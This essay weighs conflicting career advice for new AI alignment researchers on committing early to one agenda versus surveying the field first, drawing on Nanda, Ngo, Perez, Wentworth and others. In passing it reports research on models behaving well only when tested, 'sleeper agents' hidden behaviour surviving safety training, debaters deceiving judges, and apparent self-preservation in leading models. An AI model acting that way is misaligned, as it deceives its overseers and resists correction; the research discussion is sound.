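# Whether New Alignment Researchers Should Commit to One Research Agenda Early: The Conflicting Advice and What It Assumes

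## What committing to an agenda means, and where the advice conflicts

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend and limiting the harm when they don't. It overlaps heavily with technical AI safety, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) defines as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. The field is young, and its members disagree about which work helps. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (CharlieRS, 2022), a guide that drew on comments from more than a dozen people in and around the field, most researchers thought most alignment research other than their own was somewhere between useless and harmful.

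People entering the field therefore must choose what to work on without a consensus to follow, and experienced researchers give them conflicting advice about how to choose. Some advise starting concrete research within weeks, usually in an existing line of work. Others advise surveying first, which means reading and thinking about several lines of work, or about the whole problem, before choosing one.

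### What a research agenda is

A research agenda is a line of work with its own problem, methods and theory of change, which is an account of how success would make AI safer. Arb's catalogue sorts the field by agenda and, for many of them, gives the theory of change, the main critics and an estimate of staff. Agendas vary widely in size, with an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers on "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and more than 500 on the routine adjustment of models after their main training. The catalogue's compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the agendas, so it is better for finding agendas than for judging them.

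Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal workings of neural networks to explain how they compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the subject, contrasts it with behavioural testing, which measures what a model does without explaining how. Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) includes an exercise for beginners. The student collects 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, runs them through a small language model, and records the numbers in one of its middle layers. The student then subtracts the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones to get a direction in the model's internal space. Finally, the student adds that direction back in while the model writes, and checks whether a second model rates the new text as happier.

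Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. People train today's models partly by judging their answers, which stops working once the answers are too long or too difficult for people to judge. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides between them, in the hope that people can spot a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists debate alongside several related schemes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

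Agent foundations is the agenda furthest from current systems. Its researchers try to define agents, goals and abstractions mathematically, and to state what it would mean for an agent to be aligned, whatever it is built from. They hope to find impossibility results and necessary conditions, and eventually to design systems that stay safe even while modifying themselves. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) placed this work within "alignment theory". He was not optimistic about any direction in that category, though he thought even partial success could matter a great deal.

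Interpretability researchers measure and alter the inside of a network, oversight researchers run experiments on how a weaker judge can check a stronger system, and agent foundations researchers write definitions and prove theorems.

Committing to an agenda means using its problem and methods to decide what to learn, whom to ask for supervision and what to count as progress, for long enough that leaving would waste some of the researcher's effort. How much it would waste depends on the agenda. Coding and experimental skills carry over from one empirical agenda to another, but CharlieRS warns that theoretical alignment work builds fewer transferable skills and earns less credibility outside the field.

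### How a newcomer meets the choice

New researchers often first encounter alignment through an introductory course, which doesn't require them to commit to a research agenda. The AGI Safety Fundamentals programme, which CharlieRS recommended in 2022, took around five hours a week for eight weeks.

A newcomer may make their first real choice of agenda when applying to a training programme. MATS, a programme based in Berkeley, places new alignment researchers with senior mentors for about three months. CharlieRS describes it as a structured way to absorb one mentor's view of the world. Applicants to Nanda's group within MATS are applying to do interpretability, and many who are entirely new to the subject spend a weekend on a small project for the application.

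Other people face the choice alone when they look for a first project, because even a small problem comes from somebody's agenda. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a researcher at the safety organisation Timaeus suggests finding an open problem that looks doable in a weekend, and expects it to take longer.

A recent graduate commenting on Nanda's guide asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks picking an agenda, since everything one learns afterwards depends on that choice.

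The abilities a graduate needs to choose an agenda well develop mostly after the choice. One of them is research taste, the learned ability to tell which questions and approaches are promising. Taste is slow to learn because its feedback loop, the time between trying something and learning whether it worked, is long. The happy-and-sad exercise can produce a result the same day. Testing a judgement that some problem deserves six months of work may take the whole six months, so a researcher who works on one such problem at a time gets about two tests a year. Feedback is even worse in theoretical work, because a correct theorem may have no bearing on any system that anyone builds.

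The other missing ability is an inside view, a position worked out through one's own reasoning rather than taken from experts. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for a prediction made from the details of a case without checking how often similar things happen.) Its opposite is deference, which means acting on another person's judgement without checking the reasons for it. Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), argues that the difference is one of degree. A beginner may think advanced AI is dangerous because clever people say so. A year later the same person may have a detailed argument about how training could produce a system with the wrong goals, but still trust others on whether such systems will arrive at all. He compares a PhD to a training programme for acquiring an inside view of one research area, which takes years, and he thinks the question of whether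 advanced AI threatens humanity's survival is harder than most thesis topics.

That comparison makes it unreasonable to demand that newcomers have a complete inside view before they start any work. But it doesn't show how developed that view should be before they commit several years to an agenda.

### Three questions that the advice runs together

"Commit early" and "survey first" sound like two answers to one question. Each bundles together answers to three:

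- When should hands-on work begin?
- How long should one stay with one agenda?
- Whose judgement picks the problem?

Suppose a newcomer called Ines has a physics degree, writes decent Python and has just finished an introductory course. She might start an interpretability experiment on Monday because a mentor suggested it, then drop it after three weeks for a debate experiment that the same mentor suggested. In that case she starts early, stays briefly and defers to someone else's judgement. Or she might read for four months, decide that she trusts one senior researcher more than the others, and work on that person's agenda for three years. She then starts late and stays long, but still defers. She could also start on Monday with a problem that she herself believes is central, and work on it for years. When to start, how long to stay and whether to defer are separate choices with two options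 each, so she has eight possible policies, not just the two in the usual debate.

They are not equally likely in practice. If Ines starts on Monday, she has had little time to form a view of her own, so she is more likely to take on somebody else's problem. A three-month programme with a named mentor settles the start date and most of the choice of problem, but leaves open how long she stays with that problem.

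Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom CharlieRS quotes at length, shows why the separation matters. Shah describes people who enter an area, look at what others are doing, and spend minutes or perhaps hours considering why anyone would do it. He thinks this is a great way to get started and says he did it himself. But he worries that they then continue for years without asking again how their work leads to the outcome they want, which he expects to make much of it far less useful than it could be. Classifying his view as either "commit early" or "survey first" would therefore leave out part of it.

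The third question also depends on the job. CharlieRS distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and directing good projects, from research contributors, who add it mainly by carrying projects out quickly. Contributors can do useful work by relying on a lead's judgement, provided it is good, but leads have to answer the question themselves.

### The two main positions

The first position, which Nanda's guide states most fully, is that newcomers should learn the minimum and start small experiments within about a month, usually inside an existing agenda. On this view, they will develop taste and an inside view by doing research, preferably with a mentor whose judgment they can rely on until then.

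The second view, from John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), is that newcomers should first work out which problems matter most and why existing approaches may fail to solve them. Wentworth argues that the field is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share basic concepts or methods, so it needs people who have not adopted senior researchers' strategies.

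Some advisers take neither side. CharlieRS says the answer depends on how much control the newcomer will have over the direction of the work. The Timaeus researcher advises people to start on a project almost immediately, but says they don't need to know yet which field they will end up in.

The two positions are closer on timing than they sound. Wentworth, too, tells readers with a broad technical background to try working on the problem and see how it goes. The positions disagree more about whose judgement new researchers should rely on to choose a problem.

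### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the two policies. Other kinds of evidence are available, but some deserve more weight than others in judging which policy would work better for a given newcomer.

The strongest evidence is counts of outcomes, such as how many alumni of a programme now work in the field. These counts at least include people for whom things went badly, but programmes select their entrants, and strong applicants might have found work anyway. Interviews with employers are nearly as strong because they show what hiring managers reward, though managers can reward the wrong thing. Interviews about research strategy are weaker for this purpose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024, asked researchers for their inside views on what would reduce the risk. The answers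 show what researchers believe about the problem but give little guidance on how a beginner should spend the first year.

Career histories show that a path is possible, but not how often it works, because people who took the same path and gave up seldom write guides about it. Programme rules show how organisers choose to allocate places and money, which is useful evidence because giving an opinion commits neither. But some of those rules exist for practical reasons. A three-month programme can't let participants spend two months reading, even if its organisers value reading.

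Written advice is the most plentiful kind of evidence, but the weakest evidence of results. It is useful for the reasons it gives, which readers can check against the other kinds of evidence. The advisers are fairly open about its limits. Nanda calls his opinion of his own subject "incredibly biased", and Wentworth says repeatedly that he is writing for a particular sort of person.

Models fall outside this ranking because they show only what follows from their assumptions. In a small model from Nanda, ten good researchers hold ten different views, and a newcomer gives each a 10% chance of being right. Nanda argues that picking one researcher at random and adopting that person's agenda completely is better than spreading one's belief evenly, because full immersion produces much more research. Let *f*(*x*) be the useful output from giving a share *x* of one's effort to the correct agenda,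 and suppose that exactly one of the ten is correct. Full adoption then yields *f*(1)/10 in expectation, and splitting effort ten ways yields *f*(1/10) for certain. Full adoption is better only if *f*(1) is more than ten times *f*(1/10), meaning that ten times the effort produces more than ten times the output. That seems plausible for research, where a tenth of a researcher's attention may produce nothing.

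The example leaves out the option that the second position recommends, which is to spend some time raising the 10% chance of picking the right agenda. Assuming output is proportional to the time left, a survey that takes a fifth of the available time increases expected output when it raises that chance above 12.5%. Whether a few months of reading can do that for a beginner is an empirical question.

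A proper test would randomly assign similar newcomers to commit early or to survey the field first, follow them for several years, and score how useful their research was. The scoring might be harder than the random assignment, because the two camps disagree about which alignment research is useful.

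## Written advice to start hands-on research within weeks

Nanda has written the most detailed plan for starting research early. Ngo gave newcomers similar advice in 2023, as did a researcher at the AI company Anthropic in a 2024 interview. All three want beginners to run experiments before they have a complete view of the field, but none tells them to stay in one agenda for years.

### Nanda's three stages

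Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He wrote his September 2025 guide for people who want to do mechanistic interpretability and already know basic Python and some machine learning. He gives them at most a month, or about 200 working hours, to learn the essentials. Someone who studies in the evenings can therefore take longer.

During that month, beginners write a small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch and learn to code a few standard techniques. In activation patching, for instance, they copy some of the internal numbers from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. Nanda wants beginners to read at least one paper closely and skim the others. He thinks people from academic backgrounds often spend months reading papers before they write any code. He advises beginners to move on when the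 month ends, even though they won't feel ready, because they will notice which gaps matter once they have a project.

The student then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Many of his suggestions involve repeating a published result and then extending it. One starts from a paper that traced language models' refusal of requests to a single direction in a model's internal space. Testing the same method on a newer model is easy because the student can reuse the paper's data, but applying it to something other than refusal is harder. Another suggested project is to try as many techniques as possible to find a secret word trained into a model.

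Nanda also says that a student who has learned nothing in two hours should change approach, and that it's fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. But he warns against switching ideas so often that one never learns how to get unstuck. He recommends ending each project with at least an hour spent reviewing what worked and what didn't.

In the third stage, students work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, they switch to something else unless the project looks truly promising. They also start to practise finding research ideas. Nanda suggests writing down at least 20 in an hour, rating each privately, then comparing the ratings with a mentor's.

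Someone working full-time would reach the first sprint six to eight weeks after starting. By then they would have finished two to twenty small projects, depending on how long each took.

These rules discourage commitment to any single project. Nanda's view on committing to an agenda is less clear, because his readers have already picked one. His earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, was explicitly for people who were fairly new to the subject but knew they wanted to learn it. The 2025 guide does tell readers who are motivated by safety to look at other areas. Nanda names evaluations of dangerous behaviour, scalable oversight, and AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. He considers the last two neglected compared with his own field.

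He also gives readers a reason not to get attached to any one line of work within interpretability: some become very popular for a year or so before the field finds their limits and moves on. Newcomers who learn from older papers often join too late. He includes some of his own past research among these fads. He used to be very excited about reverse-engineering entire models into something people could understand, but he now calls that dream "basically doomed" and thinks other approaches look more promising.

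Nanda takes a similar view of longer commitments. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said PhD students should often leave early if they get a research job they expect to go better. He admitted he was biased because he had persuaded one student to leave and join his team. But he also said the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that PhDs are often better for learning to do this because students can work on whatever they like. His three stages mostly teach people to work within an existing agenda.

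### Why research taste comes last

Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly a researcher gets feedback on them. Feedback on writing and debugging code comes within minutes or hours. It takes days for exploring a problem without getting stuck, and weeks for knowing when to abandon a project. Feedback is slowest for having good research ideas, which he considers the core of taste. He advises learning the skills with fast feedback first and mostly ignoring taste at the start.

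Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, defends this order by comparing a researcher's intuition to a neural network in training, which needs many examples before it becomes reliable. A student who runs five experiments a day sees about a hundred outcomes in a working month, but may not find out in that time whether one choice of problem was good. A student who practised choosing problems from the first week would therefore learn very little per week, and would lack the skills needed to learn from the result.

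Until their research taste improves, beginners can rely on someone else's by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. A mentor can also help them develop taste faster. Before each meeting, the student writes down what they expect the mentor to say, then asks about every difference, which gives them feedback within minutes.

However, that feedback measures agreement with the mentor, not whether the mentor is right about which problems are worth solving. A student who learns to predict the mentor perfectly will also have learned the mentor's mistakes. Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor taste.

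Another reason he gives for not trusting a beginner's taste is that people tend to become confident in research directions before they learn to recognise bad ones. He thinks it can be useful to chase an exciting idea once or twice and watch it fail. His point applies to people who survey first, because someone who reads for three months and becomes certain about the best agenda has not tested that certainty against any results. It also applies to someone whose first few experiments went well.

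In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says he wrote this advice for people in interpretability, and hopes it is useful in any experimental science with short feedback loops and "possibly even beyond that". It may apply less well to agent foundations, which has no equivalent of running a hundred experiments a month.

### How long to spend choosing an agenda

A recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing an agenda. Nanda didn't specify a length of time. He replied that he is "a big fan of exploring", but that one of the best ways to explore is to start learning an agenda's basics. He expected a weekend project to teach people much more about whether they want to do interpretability than a lot of reading and thinking would.

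He said trying things is less helpful for people whose priority is to think deeply about theories of change rather than to find out what suits them. He also thought it valuable to understand the key recent papers in each subfield. But he worried that people like the graduate often spend all their time looking for the best possible thing to do and never do it. One reader recognised the habit. They would follow links from one article to the next, and each would convince them to do something different, so they learned less than if they had just tried something.

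Nanda claims that a short project is a good test of whether someone wants to do a kind of work. His reply therefore supports a narrower claim than "choose your agenda by doing research". The graduate had also asked how to prioritise between agendas, and for that Nanda recommends some reading.

Ines, the physics graduate, could follow all of this advice in about a month. She could spend one weekend on a small project in each of the four areas Nanda names, and read a few recent papers on that area during the week. She would have started hands-on work immediately and surveyed four agendas before choosing one.

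### Ngo's advice in 2023

Ngo published *AGI safety career advice* on 1 May 2023, mainly for students and people early in their careers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do.) He assumed his readers already agreed with him that making AGI safe was the best way for them to have a large impact. The podcast Manifold describes him as an independent researcher who has since resigned from OpenAI. His later advice puts more emphasis on thinking.

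His first recommendation to people without much research experience was to find the best mentor they could. He thought the field had too few mentors, and that most of the best ones did not yet work on alignment. Newcomers might therefore do better in a professor's lab outside the field, as long as the professor was keen to supervise something relevant to alignment. Someone who followed this advice would choose a mentor before an agenda, and might spend their first year on a problem outside any alignment agenda.

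Ngo also told junior researchers to get hands-on. He had seen many who wanted to do "conceptual research", which means thinking about the alignment problem at a high level. He advised them to assume that such work was useless until it led to code or theorems, and that they would have to produce these themselves. He thought senior researchers might be able to think about solutions in the abstract, using intuitions from earlier hands-on work, but that a junior researcher who planned to do this would predictably end up doing nothing useful. His main exception was threat modelling, the study of how AI could cause a catastrophe, though he considered most of that too vague as well.

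Ngo's rule allows theoretical work, since theorems count. A newcomer to agent foundations would satisfy it by proving results, but not by writing essays about the nature of agency.

Finally, he told people from physics and mathematics, who often expected to have to study theory for a long time first, that they could start quickly. He thought that first-year university mathematics was enough for deep learning research, that coding skill mattered much more, and that they could learn many of the main ideas in alignment along the way.

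The claim about prerequisites is easier to check than the one about conceptual work, because a physicist can test it by trying to replicate a paper. The claim about conceptual work rests on Ngo's impression of the junior researchers he had met, and he doesn't say how many had tried it or what became of their work. Even if most of them failed, they might not have done more good by coding, because he also says that most research of every kind fails.

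*AGI safety career advice* does not recommend committing to one agenda for the long term. It comes closest in Ngo's advice to people entering AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. He told them to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it, and thought they might publish something new within six months. But he added that they did not need to stay with it. The topic was meant to give them something concrete to investigate, and they would learn about related subjects along the way. He called starting with broad strategic questions a bad plan.

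He advised technical researchers to start quickly but warned that most whole research directions don't succeed. He told them to look hard for the core intuitions about why a direction would work, which could be hidden under mathematics or complicated algorithms. He described this as a form of conceptual research too, done to guide their own work rather than to publish. So he wanted newcomers to examine the case for an agenda, but not to make that their job.

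He also gave them a shortcut by listing directions he found promising and others he thought newcomers overrated. The second list included Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that different minds tend to divide the world into similar concepts. A commenter objected that the critiques Ngo cited found its core intuitions promising and saw the weaknesses elsewhere, which by Ngo's own standard might make the agenda a better choice than average. A newcomer would need to read the critiques to judge who was right.

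### Experiments before the full justification

Ethan Perez gives the most direct defence of starting a project before fully working out the reasons for it in *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview published in April 2024. Perez works at Anthropic and supervises outside researchers through MATS and a similar fellowship. He described two ways to pick a project. Working top-down, he starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he starts with a technique or result that looks interesting and a rough idea of why it might matter, then works out the rest during or after the first experiments.

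One of Perez's bottom-up projects was about situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether someone is training or testing it. A model with that ability might behave well only during tests. He knew that other researchers cared about the subject, but he had not ranked it above other problems or spent half a day reading about it. He had an idea for a question, tried it on some models, and found the answers interesting.

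After a day or so of experiments like this, he writes up the results with a short explanation of why they might matter, sends the document to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. If the idea turns out to be unimportant, he has lost about a day.

A quick trial can also change a project that is already under way. Perez wanted a large set of questions to test whether models would express undesirable goals, such as a desire for power. He had crowd workers writing them, and each round took about a week. Eventually he spent a weekend getting a language model to write the questions instead, and by the end he had a working method that could produce hundreds of tests. He learned a lot that weekend about how to do the project, but little about whether it was worth doing.

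Perez said the pure bottom-up approach would probably be less effective for junior researchers unless they had a mentor who could give them a good direction or check that their own was well motivated. They can start experiments before they fully understand why the direction is worth pursuing, but their mentor should understand it.

Perez checks whether a project is important by writing two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, then sending them to researchers whose views on safety he respects. The most useful comment at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. He also gave an example in which thinking came before experiments. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week considering what kinds of deliberately misaligned models the team should build. This helped lead to their "sleeper agents" work, in which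 standard safety training failed to remove hidden bad behaviour from some models. Perez said that researchers "almost can't get empirical feedback" on a choice like that one.

Perez's advice to juniors does favour working on one project at a time. He thinks each project takes a fixed amount of time every week for meetings, reading and keeping track of the code, and that new researchers need more time for this. In his rough figures, a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, and one who spends 30 hours gets about 10 useful hours. Someone who splits 40 hours between two projects would then get almost nothing from either, while 40 hours on one project would yield at least 20 useful hours. These figures are illustrative and Perez did not measure them, but if they are even roughly right, newcomers should try agendas one after another rather than several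 at once.

Perez also recommends working with someone who has a strong view of the field, even if that view is controversial and the newcomer is unsure about it. He had seen people learn a lot from Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher with firm opinions, because they came away with a detailed model of how Hendrycks thinks. Others had worked with Perez, disagreed with how he does research, and discovered that they wanted to do something else. On this account, deferring to one person for a while is a way to develop an inside view. In 2022, Nanda disputed how much newcomers need inside views, but Perez treats them as a benefit of working this way.

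But the people Perez remembers leaving are a selected group. Others may have stayed because the work persuaded them, or because they had acquired friends, skills and publications in the area that made it hard to leave. An outside observer couldn't tell these reasons apart. Perez does recommend that researchers guard against drifting by keeping other promising projects in mind, discussing them with people, and sometimes pausing for a week to test one. Like Nanda and Ngo, he advises giving a project full attention without promising to stay in its agenda.

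A commenter on the interview thought Perez's method would lead to mediocre work. They described it as starting from what looks quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about, and expected it to produce publications that someone else would have produced anyway. Perez answered that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He also acknowledged that the approach suits people who think some existing agendas are promising but lack good execution.

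### Whether early projects show which agenda matters

The strongest argument for learning by doing is that it tests personal fit. A newcomer can read about interpretability for a month without finding out whether they enjoy studying confusing plots for hours. Ngo thought that, for impact, the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one mattered more than the other differences between most pairs of jobs in the field.

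Early projects say much less about importance. Suppose that Ines spends a weekend on interpretability, and that it goes well and she enjoys it. Say this had an 80% chance of happening if she is suited to the work and a 40% chance if she isn't. If she began at 50% confidence that she is suited to it, she should now be at about 67%, because

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

But her confidence that interpretability will help make advanced AI safe should hardly change, because her weekend was about equally likely to go well either way. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on them.

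An independent researcher commenting on *AGI safety career advice* made a similar distinction, recommending fast feedback but noting that knowing whether something is working is different from knowing whether it is valuable. They also suspected that people find working without feedback so hard that they drift towards research that is easy to do on a small scale, and gave interpretability as the main example. If that is right, newcomers who sample agendas through small projects will tend to choose the ones that are easiest to try that way. Perez treats a month of setup before the first experiment as a warning sign, but says that a long setup may have been worthwhile for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and may have taken many person-months to get going.

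Thinking can sometimes find a problem with an agenda that a small experiment would miss. Another commenter on *AGI safety career advice* used debate as an example. Debate works only if the AI systems are trying to win by the rules, and nothing in the scheme guarantees that training will give them that aim. Letting each system inspect the other's internals doesn't help by itself, because researchers would still need to get a system to do its best to expose deception, which is very close to the original problem. The commenter thought a newcomer would gain most from debate by working out which assumptions it needs, noticing that those are the hard part, and working on them instead.

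Someone replied in the thread that debate needn't work for arbitrarily powerful systems, only until researchers have an AI that can help align its successor. The commenter answered that nobody knew how far they could push debate before it became dangerous. The exchange didn't settle whether debate is worth working on, but it showed that the answer depends on whether debate stays safe long enough to reach such an AI. A beginner's weekend experiment with two small models would not have answered the question or shown what it depends on.

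Hands-on work can still provide some evidence about importance if the project includes a comparison with something simpler. Nanda describes a project he supervised on apparent self-preservation in leading models. The team began by looking only at the models' outputs, which worked so well that they never needed more sophisticated methods. Researchers can learn something from such results about how much interpretability tools add. A student who only checks whether a tool works learns less about whether anyone needs it.

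Nanda doesn't claim that experiments are the best way to learn everything. In *My Research Process*, he treats the strategic picture of a field, including which problems are important, as one component of taste. Compared with intuition, he says, it is "much easier to learn from reading papers" and talking to experts. His doubts about reverse engineering came from years of results across the field, which a newcomer can learn about in an afternoon but couldn't reproduce in a month of small projects.

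Months of reading may not teach a beginner to judge importance well. Nanda warns that new researchers tend to assume that everything in a paper was done for a good reason, when many papers are flawed or false. Perez has seen many juniors spend a month reading about alignment. He says that people can become discouraged because someone has written a convincing critique of every idea, and then decide they need up to three months to work out what to do. Neither he nor Nanda compared these people with similar ones who started research sooner, so their observations show that long periods of reading can go badly, but not how often.

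The limits of early projects matter more if agendas differ greatly in value and a newcomer can tell which are better. Suppose Ines would be three times as productive in interpretability as in scalable oversight. She should choose interpretability unless she thinks oversight is more than three times as important. If agendas differ in importance only by a factor of two, she should choose by fit. If most of them will fail completely, as Ngo expects, importance could easily outweigh fit, but only if she can identify the ones that won't. If she still couldn't tell them apart after surveying them, she should choose the one where she would be most productive.

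All three advisers expect mentors to supply most of the judgement beginners lack about what is important. *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher*, by someone finishing a PhD in AI governance, goes further, arguing that new researchers don't yet know what is impactful, so they should treat the research community as customers and respond to feedback from people they respect. In technical alignment, that feedback depends heavily on who gives it, because researchers often consider each other's agendas useless.

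Newcomers without mentors are in the weakest position. Nanda tells them to extend published papers until they find a mentor, which means relying on other researchers' judgement of what was worth studying. That is fine for practice, but a paper may be a year or more out of date as a guide to what matters now, and following it is one way newcomers end up joining fads.

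## Written advice to work out your own picture of the problem first

A newcomer without a mentor could also choose a problem by working out what stands in the way of safe AI and what to do about it. Wentworth wrote his 2021 guide for people who want to do this for a living. Later writers gave similar advice to people with mentors, because they thought many newcomers were working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding it. These advisers agree that newcomers should think about the whole problem for themselves, and most want them to start proposing solutions early, but they disagree about how much to read first.

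### Wentworth's programme for independent researchers

Wentworth was 29 and self-employed when he wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He set his own agenda and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. He wrote for readers who wanted a similar life and already had the technical skills, which he thought probably meant a graduate-level education, though not necessarily a PhD. He acknowledged that people also enter the field through mentors or jobs at research organisations, but those routes weren't his main subject.

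Wentworth's programme starts with a limited amount of reading. He advises newcomers to at least skim a list of existing approaches, then read more closely about the ones that resemble what they want to do. This helps them avoid strategies that have already failed and teaches them enough jargon to explain their own ideas. He also recommends a few pieces on why the problem may be hard. He warns that many people disagree with these pieces, and wants newcomers to know them well enough that any disagreement is informed.

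Wentworth then asks newcomers what the most important problems in alignment are and how they are going to solve them. He adapted these questions from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. Hamming used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were. He later asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among people entering alignment is to have no idea what the main obstacles are or how their work would help remove them.

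Ines might answer the first question by saying that when a question is too hard for people, they can't tell whether an AI system's answer is true. If her answer to the second question is to learn interpretability, she would also have to say what she would look for inside a network and why finding it would show that the system's answer was true.

Wentworth asks readers to forget any clever idea they already have before they work out their own picture of the problem. He cares about the reasoning that led people to choose a strategy, because arguments they collect afterwards can't improve it. If Ines already had a favourite agenda, she would have to reconsider it under his advice.

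She would still have the problem that people who know the same things tend to have the same ideas. Wentworth quotes another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, who observed that people looking for an untried direction mostly end up in the most obvious one. Wentworth's solution is to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Someone who knows programming and some machine learning and reads the same blogs as everyone else should still write up their ideas, but shouldn't be surprised if somebody has already had them.

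He considers it a very promising sign if a newcomer reads some alignment work and finds the strategy obviously wrong, for a reason that would not occur to a typical reader of LessWrong, a forum where much of the field publishes informally. A beginner can't rely on this sign alone, because people who have misunderstood a strategy may also find it obviously wrong.

Wentworth next advises newcomers to publish their strategy on LessWrong, with their reasons and plenty of examples, and to revise it in response to comments. He says experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising, but are much more likely to comment if asked directly. The posts also help newcomers get funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which he considered the best grantmaker for this work in 2021, usually wanted a clear research strategy in the application, a reference from someone its managers trusted, or public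 writing that showed the applicant understood the problem. He expected most newcomers to rely on public writing. He also guessed that a large majority of people who could answer Hamming's questions clearly got funded, but stressed that there were other ways to succeed.

Like a mentor's agreement, comments and grants only show that other people find a strategy plausible.

Wentworth guessed that the whole process would take a few months for someone with his background who knew from the beginning that they wanted to enter the field. It took him longer. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the following year before settling on alignment and agency, and got his first grant in late 2019. He had already written on LessWrong and researched some problems about agency before he left his job, so Ines, who has less experience, should expect to need more than a few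 months. His year also included a lot of trying things out, so it doesn't show that reading and thinking alone would have led him to his agenda.

For people still at school or university, Wentworth recommends studying a wide range of technical subjects. He also suggests they apply for a grant to spend a summer on an alignment project, so they can see which tools are useful. His case for independence, which draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, depends more on how mature the field is than on when hands-on work should start.

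### Joining an agenda without knowing why it helps

People who work for a mentor can avoid Hamming's questions entirely, since the mentor has already chosen the problem. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022) describes it as a trap to take up a senior researcher's agenda without understanding why it would help to solve alignment as a whole. Its two examples are Circuits, a strand of mechanistic interpretability, and infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis it can represent.

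According to the post, people in this position don't develop an inside view, and their research gets harder because they don't know what a solution has to achieve. Suppose a mentor asks Ines to find out where a language model stores a certain kind of fact. If the mentor hopes to catch models that lie, the method must work on a model that is trying to hide what it knows. If nobody has told Ines this, she could spend three months on a method that works only on cooperative models.

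The suggested remedy is for new researchers to try to solve the whole alignment problem, perhaps with a few friends. They propose a solution, look for a way to break it, patch it and repeat, which produces what the post calls an "alignment game tree". Their solutions probably won't be good, but they learn which obstacles defeat all of their proposals and what tools they have, which helps them understand what a mentor's agenda is for.

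Another trap is to start projects, often of three months or more, without a clear theory of change. The main example is people learning machine learning without knowing which problem it is for, how long to spend on it or what would make them stop. But the post acknowledges that people who insist on a complete account of how their work will help may end up doing nothing. It recommends particular caution before spending many months on a project, so its advice is compatible with Nanda's one-week projects.

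Two of the seven traps involve too much preparation. Some newcomers think they must know the literature before they can contribute ideas. The post encourages them to write down naive hypotheses first, because many people find it easier to come up with some kinds of ideas before they have absorbed everyone else's. Other newcomers spend years on mathematics and computer science, for example by working through all of a study guide by Wentworth. The post recommends learning linear algebra, probability, basic machine learning and the differentiation part of multivariable calculus first, and other things as they come up. It claims that people can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year.

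This conflicts with the view of Wentworth, who thinks a broad technical background gives people more ways to see the problem. A commenter whose view was closer to Wentworth's argued that many researchers who have made important contributions have PhDs, and that new fields have often advanced through people who spent years getting a wide education. The commenter added that nobody is close to solving alignment, so reaching the frontier quickly may only produce people who resemble the existing researchers. The reply was that there may be less than ten years left, in which case two years of study would take up a large share of the remaining time. The disagreement about how much to study is therefore partly about AI timelines.

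Using outside knowledge also has risks. Another commenter thought that people who had succeeded in other fields were less likely to defer too much, but more likely to think that most of the confusion in alignment would disappear if everyone understood the field these people came from. He admitted he had done this himself.

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* says people can overcorrect for every one of the traps, and it doesn't report how many people fall into each. Readers therefore need to know which mistake they are making. If Ines can't explain how her mentor's project would make AI safer, she should stop and think about it. If she has read for two months without writing down an idea of her own, she probably doesn't need to read more.

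### Inventing and breaking whole proposals

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* makes proposing and breaking solutions the centre of a newcomer's work. He wrote it in a day, apparently in late 2025, after about a decade of trying to solve the problem and mentoring others with what he calls "unknown success". He addresses only people who want to solve the central technical problem of designing an AGI that does what humans would want, and suggests that people who mainly want a job look for a different guide.

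He doesn't especially recommend the work, either. He thinks stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important, and that increasing human intelligence would be a better investment. He assumes that alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has done and that nobody is close to knowing how to solve it.

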